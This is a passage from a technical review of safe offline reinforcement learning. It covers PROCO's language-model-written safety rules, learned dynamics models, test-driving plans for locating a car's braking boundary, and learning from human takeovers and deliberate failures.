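| BCQ-Lag | 0.43 → 0.33 | 8.66 → 3.08 | 1 → 2 |
| COptiDICE | 0.26 → 0.25 | 3.37 → 2.95 | 1 → 1 |

The first three methods can use PROCO's feasible value function to guide the policy. The other three limit expected cost. Their costs also fell, and CPQ's fell the most of any method's, but all three still averaged about three to four times the cost limit and were safe on few additional tasks.

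The stated goal is no violations, but FISOR with PROCO still averages six unsafe steps per run, and its cost rounds to zero on only two tasks. On five of its 15 safe tasks, the reward is 0.03 or lower, on a scale where zero matches the worst run in the log. Three tasks account for more than half of the total reward, and the other 14 average 0.07.

Some of the old reward came from breaking the rule, so part of the loss was unavoidable. Zheng and colleagues also tested nine of the tasks on ordinary logs, which include violations, so those tasks give a fairer comparison. With the ordinary logs, FISOR had a cost of 0.35 and a reward of 0.30 on them. With PROCO and no violations in the training log, it had a cost of 0.36 and a reward of 0.15. PROCO therefore restored the safety lost without the violations, but only half of the reward.

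Xue and colleagues also compared PROCO's critic with a FISOR critic trained on many real violations. The two mostly agreed on which states were feasible. PROCO's critic almost never classified a state as feasible when the FISOR critic classified it as infeasible. Most disagreements were the reverse, which is consistent with the low reward. The FISOR critic can also be wrong, so the comparison doesn't measure errors against the true boundary.

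### The rule does most of the work

Xue and colleagues removed or changed one part of PROCO at a time, using FISOR as the base method.

| Version | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |
| No dynamics model | 0.19 | 1.27 | 7 |
| Log not relabelled | 0.17 | 1.01 | 9 |
| No request for a strict function | 0.17 | 1.51 | 10 |
| No checks on the function | 0.15 | 1.45 | 8 |
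| Predictions of two steps | 0.07 | 0.87 | 11 |
| Predictions of five steps | 0.15 | 4.41 | 5 |

Without the dynamics model, PROCO only relabels the log, and that alone cuts FISOR's cost from 10.70 to 1.27. The strict function marks some recorded states as unsafe, so the critic now has positive values to pass back, and the recorded steps show which states lead to unsafe ones. The dynamics model removes another 0.67 of cost, a small share of the total drop, but it raises the number of safe tasks from 7 to 15.

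The last row confirms that long predictions are dangerous. On the 12 navigation tasks, predicting five steps instead of one raised the average cost from 0.79 to 6.2. On the five speed tasks, the cost rose only from 0.15 to 0.18. Xue and colleagues explain that the networks predict a robot's own motion fairly accurately but predict less accurately on the navigation tasks.

When PROCO also used the predicted steps to train the reward critic and the policy, the cost stayed at 0.58 but the reward fell to 0.05. The average cost depended on the language model used, at 0.60 with OpenAI's o4-mini, 0.61 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.97 with DeepSeek R1.

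The version without checks used neither the 100 violations nor the safe log to correct the function. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much worse PROCO would perform with the safe log but no recorded violations.

### Can adding PROCO make a policy less safe?

Xue and colleagues argue that adding PROCO to an existing method can't make the policy less safe, however inaccurate the dynamics model is. Their theorem covers every recorded state s:

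V with PROCO ≥ V without PROCO, or V with PROCO > 0.

On a log without violations, this theorem guarantees almost nothing. The ordinary critic gives every recorded state a value of −1, the lowest possible, so any critic satisfies the first condition. The theorem would still hold if PROCO also output −1 everywhere and, like the ordinary critic, failed to show where the boundary is.

The theorem would mean more for a log that does contain violations, but its proof has a gap because it treats FISOR's lopsided average as a quantile, such as a median. A quantile's sign depends only on how many of the values are positive, so replacing one positive value with another can't change it. The sign of a lopsided average also depends on how large the values are. Suppose a state has one recorded action with Q = −1 and one with Q = 25. At τ = 0.9, V is +1.6 and the state counts as infeasible. If new data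 lowers the 25 to 5, V drops to −0.4 and the state counts as feasible, even though 5 is still positive.

The theorem also covers only the critic's values at recorded states, not the policy's behavior. In the experiments, adding PROCO sometimes made the policy less safe. On the Walker2d speed task, the cost rose from 0.39 to 2.83 for CAPS and from zero to 2.08 for LSPC, so both went from safe to unsafe. LSPC's cost on the Hopper task also rose, from 2.19 to 5.86, though that result varied widely across the three training runs. PROCO made most combinations of method and task safer, but a designer can't assume it will do the same for a new combination.

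### A model that has only seen safe driving

The obvious objection to PROCO is that a model trained on safe data is least reliable where the critic needs it. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from this problem and trains its filter to avoid both known failures and states where the model is uncertain.

Tayal and colleagues measured the effect in their simulation of a car and a round obstacle. Their method, V-OCBF, trains the barrier only on recorded steps. At run time, the filter uses a learned dynamics model to predict how an action would change the barrier's value. They compared this with a barrier whose training also used the learned model, and with a filter that used the true dynamics at run time.

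| Barrier training | Dynamics at run time | Safe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded steps | True | 99.52% | 55.91 |
| Recorded steps | Learned | 98.28% | 54.93 |
| Learned model | Learned | 94.64% | 46.40 |

Training through the model raised the share of unsafe episodes from 1.72% to 5.36%. Tayal and colleagues attribute this to the model's predictions for actions that the log doesn't support. At run time, a model error affects one decision, and the filter gets a new measurement before the next. But during training, an error becomes part of the barrier, and the update passes it back to earlier states.

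They also stopped training the run-time model early, after a quarter of the usual steps. This tripled its prediction error, but 96.32% of episodes were still safe. Using this inaccurate model at run time therefore reduced safety less than using a more accurate one during training.

The model in this test had unusually good data, because the random runs in the log covered the area around the obstacle. The learner also had the signed distance to the obstacle, so it didn't have to infer the rule. A model trained on the cautious driver's log would probably do worse near the boundary.

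The comparison supports the decision to keep PROCO's predictions short, as does the jump in cost when PROCO predicts five steps instead of one. It doesn't directly refute PROCO, which predicts only one step, takes the worst of five predictions and discards the safe ones.

Building known physics into the model can help it extrapolate. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a robot-arm model whose training penalises violations of the known equations of motion. The model needs much less data than an ordinary network, and its predicted velocities stay continuous even for movements unlike any in the data. A car model could have a built-in rule that distance shrinks by speed times time, which holds at 8 metres as well as at 80. The car's maximum braking would still have to come from a measurement or a data sheet. A training penalty also improves only the average prediction,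 so it doesn't guarantee that any single prediction obeys the physics.

### Written limits in intensive care

Medical experts have already written down many safety limits. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses two of them to train a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Oxygen saturation must be at least 92%, and urine output at least 0.5 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per hour. The log covers 18,923 intensive-care stays. Every four hours, the policy chooses how much fluid to give and the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure.

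The policy trained in a learned model that predicts a patient's next state from similar recorded cases. One version had only the two written limits, and another also had a "guardian" that penalised combinations of state and treatment outside the log. With only the written limits, the policy reached fewer unsafe states than standard care did. But its agreement with clinicians was 0.00004 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its drug doses changed far more abruptly than theirs, with a score of 50.5 against 4.34. It had moved into states and treatments that the log doesn't cover, where the model's predictions are unreliable.

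With the guardian, agreement rose to 0.55 and the doses changed about as smoothly as the clinicians' did. Estimated mortality was 1.4%, compared with 6.3% under standard care, but the estimates came from recorded data and no patient received the treatment. The log included patients who fell below the limits, so the model could learn what happens there. It couldn't have learned this from a log without violations.

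## Which new data would locate the boundary, and at what cost?

The cautious driver's log shows only that the car's boundary at 10 m/s is somewhere between 0 and 20 metres from the wall. A test driver can narrow this range by approaching at 10 m/s and braking fully at a chosen distance. A safe stop lowers the upper end of the range to that distance, and a crash raises the lower end to it.

### Five tests or eleven

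The driver needs the fewest tests if each one brakes at the middle of the remaining range. The first test is at 10 metres, which is the true boundary, so the car just touches the wall, which breaks no rule. The next four tests, at 5, 7.5, 8.75 and 9.375 metres, all end in crashes, at speeds from 7.1 down to 2.5 m/s, and narrow the boundary to a range of 0.625 metres. With slightly weaker brakes, the first test would be a very gentle crash and the other four would be safe stops, so the driver can't know in advance how many crashes this plan will cause.

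A more patient driver starts at 19 metres and moves one metre closer each time. The driver stops safely ten times, from 19 to 10 metres, then crashes at 9 metres, so the boundary lies somewhere between 9 and 10 metres.

An intermediate plan allows up to two crashes and narrows the range to one metre in at most six tests. The first test is at 14 metres. The car stops, so the next test is at 9 metres. There it crashes, so the driver goes back to 13 metres and moves closer in one-metre steps. The table compares the plans for this car, with crash energy given as a share of the energy in one crash at the full 10 m/s.

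| Plan | Safe stops | Crashes | Total crash energy | Doubt left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the range five times | 1 | 4 | 94% | 0.625 m |
| One-metre steps from 19 m | 10 | 1 | 10% | 1 m |
| 14 m, 9 m, then one-metre steps from 13 m | 5 | 1 | 10% | 1 m |

All of these plans use only a yes-or-no result, and measuring the stopping distance makes them unnecessary. If a car brakes fully 19 metres from the wall and stops 9 metres short of it, it needed 10 metres to stop. This takes one test with no crash, and it works just as well on an empty road. But many tasks have no such measurement. When a robot arm pulls a block out of a tower, the tower either falls or stays up, and nobody knows how to measure how close it came to falling.

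### Why a bad crash teaches little

Suppose the driver brakes fully only 2 metres from the wall. The car crashes at 8.9 m/s, and the range that could contain the boundary shrinks from 0–20 metres to 2–20. A crash from 9 metres happens at 3.2 m/s and shrinks the range to 9–20. Adding a safe stop from 11 metres narrows it to 9–11. Two tests near the boundary, one on each side, therefore narrow the range more than any number of crashes from braking close to the wall, and they do less damage.

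A crash is evidence that a state was infeasible only if the driver did everything possible to avoid it. A car that coasts without braking hits the wall whether it starts 5 metres away or 50, so its crash is little help in locating the boundary.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, warn that crash data alone may not be enough to train automated cars, because training also requires near misses in which the car avoided the crash. They add that much of a crash recording may contain nothing critical until another road user does something dangerous.

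A learner can search for the most useful states to label. *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions* (2022) searches near the edge of a learned barrier for states where the car is moving in the wrong direction. It labels each state by a majority vote of its nearest recorded neighbours and retrains the barrier, which changes the barrier's shape considerably. In the careful drivers' log, all the neighbours are safe, so the vote would label every state safe. The search could still be used to choose where to run a test.

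### How much damage does a learner need?

One crash at 9 metres is enough for the car because the driver knows 8 metres must be worse. Without this knowledge, a learner has to test every case separately. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) calculate how much testing this takes in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*.

In the simplest case, the learner faces a row of machines, some of which occasionally cause damage. It tries machines at random and drops each one the first time it causes damage. It never drops a harmless machine, and each unsafe machine causes damage only once. A machine that causes damage with probability μ is tried 1/μ times on average before the learner drops it. With five unsafe machines that each cause damage 10% of the time, the learner makes about 50 risky tries and suffers damage five times.

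Their theorems give upper bounds on the number of risky tries, but a short argument also gives a lower bound on damage. If a learner rejects a machine that has not yet caused damage, it might be rejecting a safe one, because a safe machine could have produced the same record. Without outside knowledge, a learner that must find every unsafe machine and never reject a safe one therefore has to suffer damage from each unsafe machine at least once.

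Learning which machines are unsafe takes more accidents when some damage is tolerated. Suppose a machine counts as unsafe only if it causes damage more than 10% of the time. One accident is no longer enough to show that a machine is unsafe, so Castellano and colleagues run a statistical test on each machine. If the test is allowed to wrongly reject a machine with a damage rate of 5% or less at most one time in 20, their bound is 146 tries for each unsafe machine. A machine with a damage rate just above 10% would cause about 15 accidents in that many tries, instead of one.

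They extend the first-damage rule to actions with delayed consequences. The learner marks an action as unsafe if it causes damage, or if it leads to a state in which every action is already marked. The second case requires no new damage, because the learner passes old damage back to earlier states, as FISOR's update does. The expected number of samples is at most

(L+1)·(N/ρ)·ln(N+1),

where N is the number of combinations of state and action, ρ is the smallest probability of any possible transition, and L is the longest delay before damage can appear.

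In the test, a simulated robot moves around an obstacle in a five-metre square. Its position, heading and steering are divided into 28,224 combinations, so the bound is about 289,000 samples even without delays or randomness. The robot trained for two million episodes, choosing randomly among actions it had not yet marked. A second learner then used the result to practise reaching a goal, and succeeded in all 100 test runs. An ordinary learner succeeded in 49 after 20,000 episodes of practice, and still in 49 after 50,000. The comparison doesn't count the two million earlier episodes, many of which could have ended in a collision. The theorem also assumes the learner can start from any chosen state, including one just before a crash, which is realistic only in a simulator.

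*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), by the same four researchers, deals with damage in operation instead of training. It calculates the smallest number of damaging steps that a run from a given state must be allowed if the controller acts as well as possible. The feasible states are those where this number is 0. For the car, it is 0 at 12 metres and 1 at 8 metres. The calculation starts with 0 for every state and adds damage wherever a possible transition causes it. If the learner has only a log without damage, the number stays at 0 everywhere, so this critic is flat too.

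Castellano and colleagues also show that the best policy under a damage budget must track the damage so far. The test driver who is allowed two crashes also keeps count. If the car had crashed at 14 metres, the driver would have gone back to 19 and continued in one-metre steps, because only one more crash would have been allowed.

### How seldom ordinary driving gets there

Instead of running tests, a company could wait for ordinary driving to produce the missing events. Liu and Feng cite an estimate that cars as safe as human drivers would cover about 100 million miles per fatal crash. For automated cars tested in California in 2021, they put the rate of disengagements, in which the automated system gives up control or a person takes it away, at one per 50,000 miles. Disengagements were therefore about 2,000 times as frequent as fatal crashes would be at the human level. (Both figures are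 several years old, and the disengagement rate depends on the cars and the roads.)

Collecting more miles helps little if most of them carry no information about safety. At each training step, the learner estimates from a sample of data how a small change to its network would affect performance. Liu and Feng assume that only a share ρ of the data is informative about safety and that the rest adds only noise that averages to zero. Under a further independence assumption, they prove that dropping the uninformative data reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of at least 1/ρ, which is a million if one sample in a million is informative.

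The first step is to find the informative samples. Liu and Feng mention a proposal by Tesla to compare the human driver's actions with what the automated system would have done and keep the cases where they differ. This needs no crash and puts nobody at extra risk. But it doesn't show what would have happened if the system had been driving, so it can't distinguish a harmless disagreement from one that would have been fatal.

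### What does a takeover show?

Takeovers are common by comparison, and companies already record them. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) trained a sidewalk robot on takeovers from its own test runs. A network learned to predict from the camera image which actions would make the human monitor take over, and the robot chose actions that avoided this. On real sidewalks, it did better than the imitation and reinforcement learning methods they compared it with.

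Several methods reverse the misleading "no violation" label on the last state before a rescue. *UniIntervene++* (2026) lists one that gives a negative reward when a takeover starts, and another that uses takeovers both as corrections and as evidence of how much people trust the robot. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes a third, Expert Intervention Learning. Because people react late, this method marks states as bad from shortly before the takeover until shortly before the person hands back control.

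Marking the last second before a takeover as bad could easily put the car's boundary in the wrong place. Suppose a monitor loses confidence at 24 metres and 10 m/s, and a second later, at 14 metres, presses the brake as hard as possible. The method would exclude everything from 24 to 14 metres, although the car could have stopped from anywhere in that range. The most useful part of the recording comes after the takeover, when the car stops 4 metres from the wall, which shows that it needs 10 metres to stop. The method can use this only if the log records who was braking and how hard.

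But the label "unsafe" would be correct for the safety-cable rescue at 8 metres. So the log also has to record whether the rescuer used something the controller doesn't have.

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) try to correct for supervisors' late reactions. They assume that a supervisor steps in when the errors of the last few seconds add up to more than a threshold α, which is higher for a distracted supervisor than for an attentive one. Suppose one stretch of driving led to a takeover at α = 10, and another led to none at α = 5. The first must contain more error, because its total is above 10 and the second's is at most 5. If the thresholds are swapped, the first total is above 5 and the second is at most 10, so the pair can't be ranked. The method trains a cost function on the pairs that can be ranked, and people estimate α for each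 takeover afterwards.

In simulated driving and a simulated humanoid task, Zhu and colleagues report fewer crashes than with methods that ignore the delay. Their cost function still measures accumulated error rather than feasibility. They also assume zero cost whenever the expert is in control. An expert who takes over 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s will crash, but the method would treat the states after the takeover as free of error. Some of their human supervisors took control too late to prevent a crash. On a real road, the monitor, any passengers and the people nearby would bear that risk.

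People also take over for reasons unrelated to safety. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that in real takeover data, the quality of the robot's current action was almost the same whether or not the person stepped in. Progress over the preceding steps distinguished the two cases better, because people tended to take over when the robot had stalled. Treating such takeovers as evidence of the safety boundary would mark states as unsafe merely because the robot was stuck.

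Even a perfectly consistent supervisor marks a different boundary from the physical one. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) analyse emergency stops, which give only a yes-or-no signal, and show that a policy that never triggers a stop must also avoid actions that lead to states where a stop is inevitable. The states where a stop is still avoidable form a feasible region defined by emergency stops instead of violations. If a supervisor stops the car whenever it comes within 3 metres of the wall, a policy that avoids all stops must start braking at least 13 metres from the wall when travelling at 10 m/s. A designer who knows the supervisor's rule can subtract the 3 metres, but supervisors can't always state their rule.

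Avoiding stops also doesn't ensure that the task gets done. In one simulation by Pronovost and colleagues, the supervisor stops a spacecraft that descends too fast near the ground. A learner that only avoids stops learns to stay away from the ground. They therefore penalise departures from an earlier policy that has some competence at the task, and with this penalty the spacecraft lands. Their method collects new emergency stops in every round of training, so it relies on a supervisor who catches each failure in time.

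### Runs marked only as bad

Other people's records already contain some violations. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, give the example of drivers running red lights. Their method trains a policy from a small set of runs known to be bad and a large set of runs that perform the task well but vary in safety. Neither set has labels for individual steps, and the method has no access to the reward or the true cost.

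The method first learns a cost between 0 and 1 for each state and action. One part of the loss trains the model to give a bad run a higher total cost than a run from the large set. If the predicted totals are 3 for the bad run and 1 for the other, the model gives the correct order a probability of 88%, and training pushes this towards 100%. Some of these comparisons are wrong because the large set also contains costly runs, but on average the bad runs have higher costs. The other part of the loss gives neighbouring steps of a run similar internal representations. The policy then imitates the large set while a critic penalises actions with a high predicted future cost.

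Burnwal and colleagues tested this on six DSRL tasks, three with speed limits and three with obstacles or hazards. Averaged over the tasks, they report a result nearly 2.8 times better than the best comparison method's. On one navigation task, they also reduced the number of bad runs from 50 to 20, 10 and 5. Performance fell gradually but stayed better than the other methods' at every size. On their cost scale, zero is the cost of CDT trained with the true rewards and costs, so a score of zero can still include violations.

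The large set in these tests also contained unsafe behaviour at many levels. If it held only the cautious driver's runs, adding five crashes by coasting drivers would help little. Every state closer than 20 metres at 10 m/s would appear only in the bad runs, so the learner could assign a high cost to 15 metres as readily as to 5. The loss that makes neighbouring steps similar would encourage this. *SafeMIL* (2025) also assumes that bad runs have a higher cost on average, and would have the same difficulty with these two sets.

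The driver who ran the red light and the pedestrians at the crossing have already borne the risk in these records, though the pedestrians had no say in it. A company that uses the recording adds no new danger, but it can't choose which violations it gets, and few of them will be near misses with full braking.

### Failing on purpose

A researcher who creates the violations can choose where they happen. *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (2017) flew a cheap drone along random straight lines until it hit something. The policy trained on these crashes then collected harder examples. Seo and colleagues used 720 recorded runs for their Jenga experiments, 90 of them failures. Both groups risked their own equipment, and a fallen Jenga tower costs almost nothing.

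Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use such data before the robot starts to learn its task. In the navigation tasks, they placed the robot in various positions and steered it at the nearest obstacle. In a task where an arm has to lift one block without knocking over the others, they guided the gripper to the block and added random movements once it was close. They then used this data to train a safety critic and a recovery policy that takes over when the critic predicts too high a risk. Both keep learning while the robot practises.

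For the block task, they collected 20,000 steps, but 1,000 were enough for good results, and performance dropped clearly only with fewer. Leaving out the initial training did much more harm than stopping the later updates. On most tasks, by contrast, a tenth of the violations that Xue and colleagues had deleted was far from enough for FISOR. The tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but the two results suggest that the number of violations a learner needs depends heavily on the task and on how the violations came about.

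Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations during practice. Their method improved it by a factor of 2 to 20 over the next best method in simulation, and by about 3 on a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. The ratio excludes the violations they deliberately caused beforehand. Their critic predicts what will happen under the robot's current policy, so its boundary moves as the policy changes. For the car, steering at the wall without braking would give the critic data on many crashes but not on the last point at which braking works. To find that point, the test driver would have to brake fully at many different distances.

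Such tests are safer at low speeds. At 2 m/s the car's boundary is 0.4 metres from the wall, and the worst possible crash has 4% of the energy of one at 10 m/s. If stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, the driver can multiply the result by 25 to get the boundary at 10 m/s. This also multiplies any error by 25, so if the slow tests put the boundary at 0.5 metres instead of 0.4, the calculation gives 12.5 metres instead of 10. If the tyres slip only at high speed, the calculated distance would be too short for the car to stop before the wall.

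A simulated crash takes only computing time, and the researcher can use a graded measure to find the informative crashes. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses the shortest time to collision during a run, and estimates how often that time falls below a threshold in normal traffic. Because the measure is graded, near misses also provide evidence.

The risk returns when the real machine differs from the simulated one. Liu and Feng point out that errors in modelling other road users already create such a gap. A simulator whose brakes are 10% too strong puts the boundary too close to the wall, no matter how many crashes it simulates, just as a learned model that overrates the brakes does. The people in the real car then bear the risk, although nobody was in danger during data collection. A single safe stop on a real road can expose this error.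 If both cars start braking fully 19 metres from the wall, the simulated car stops 9.9 metres from it and the real one stops 9 metres from it.
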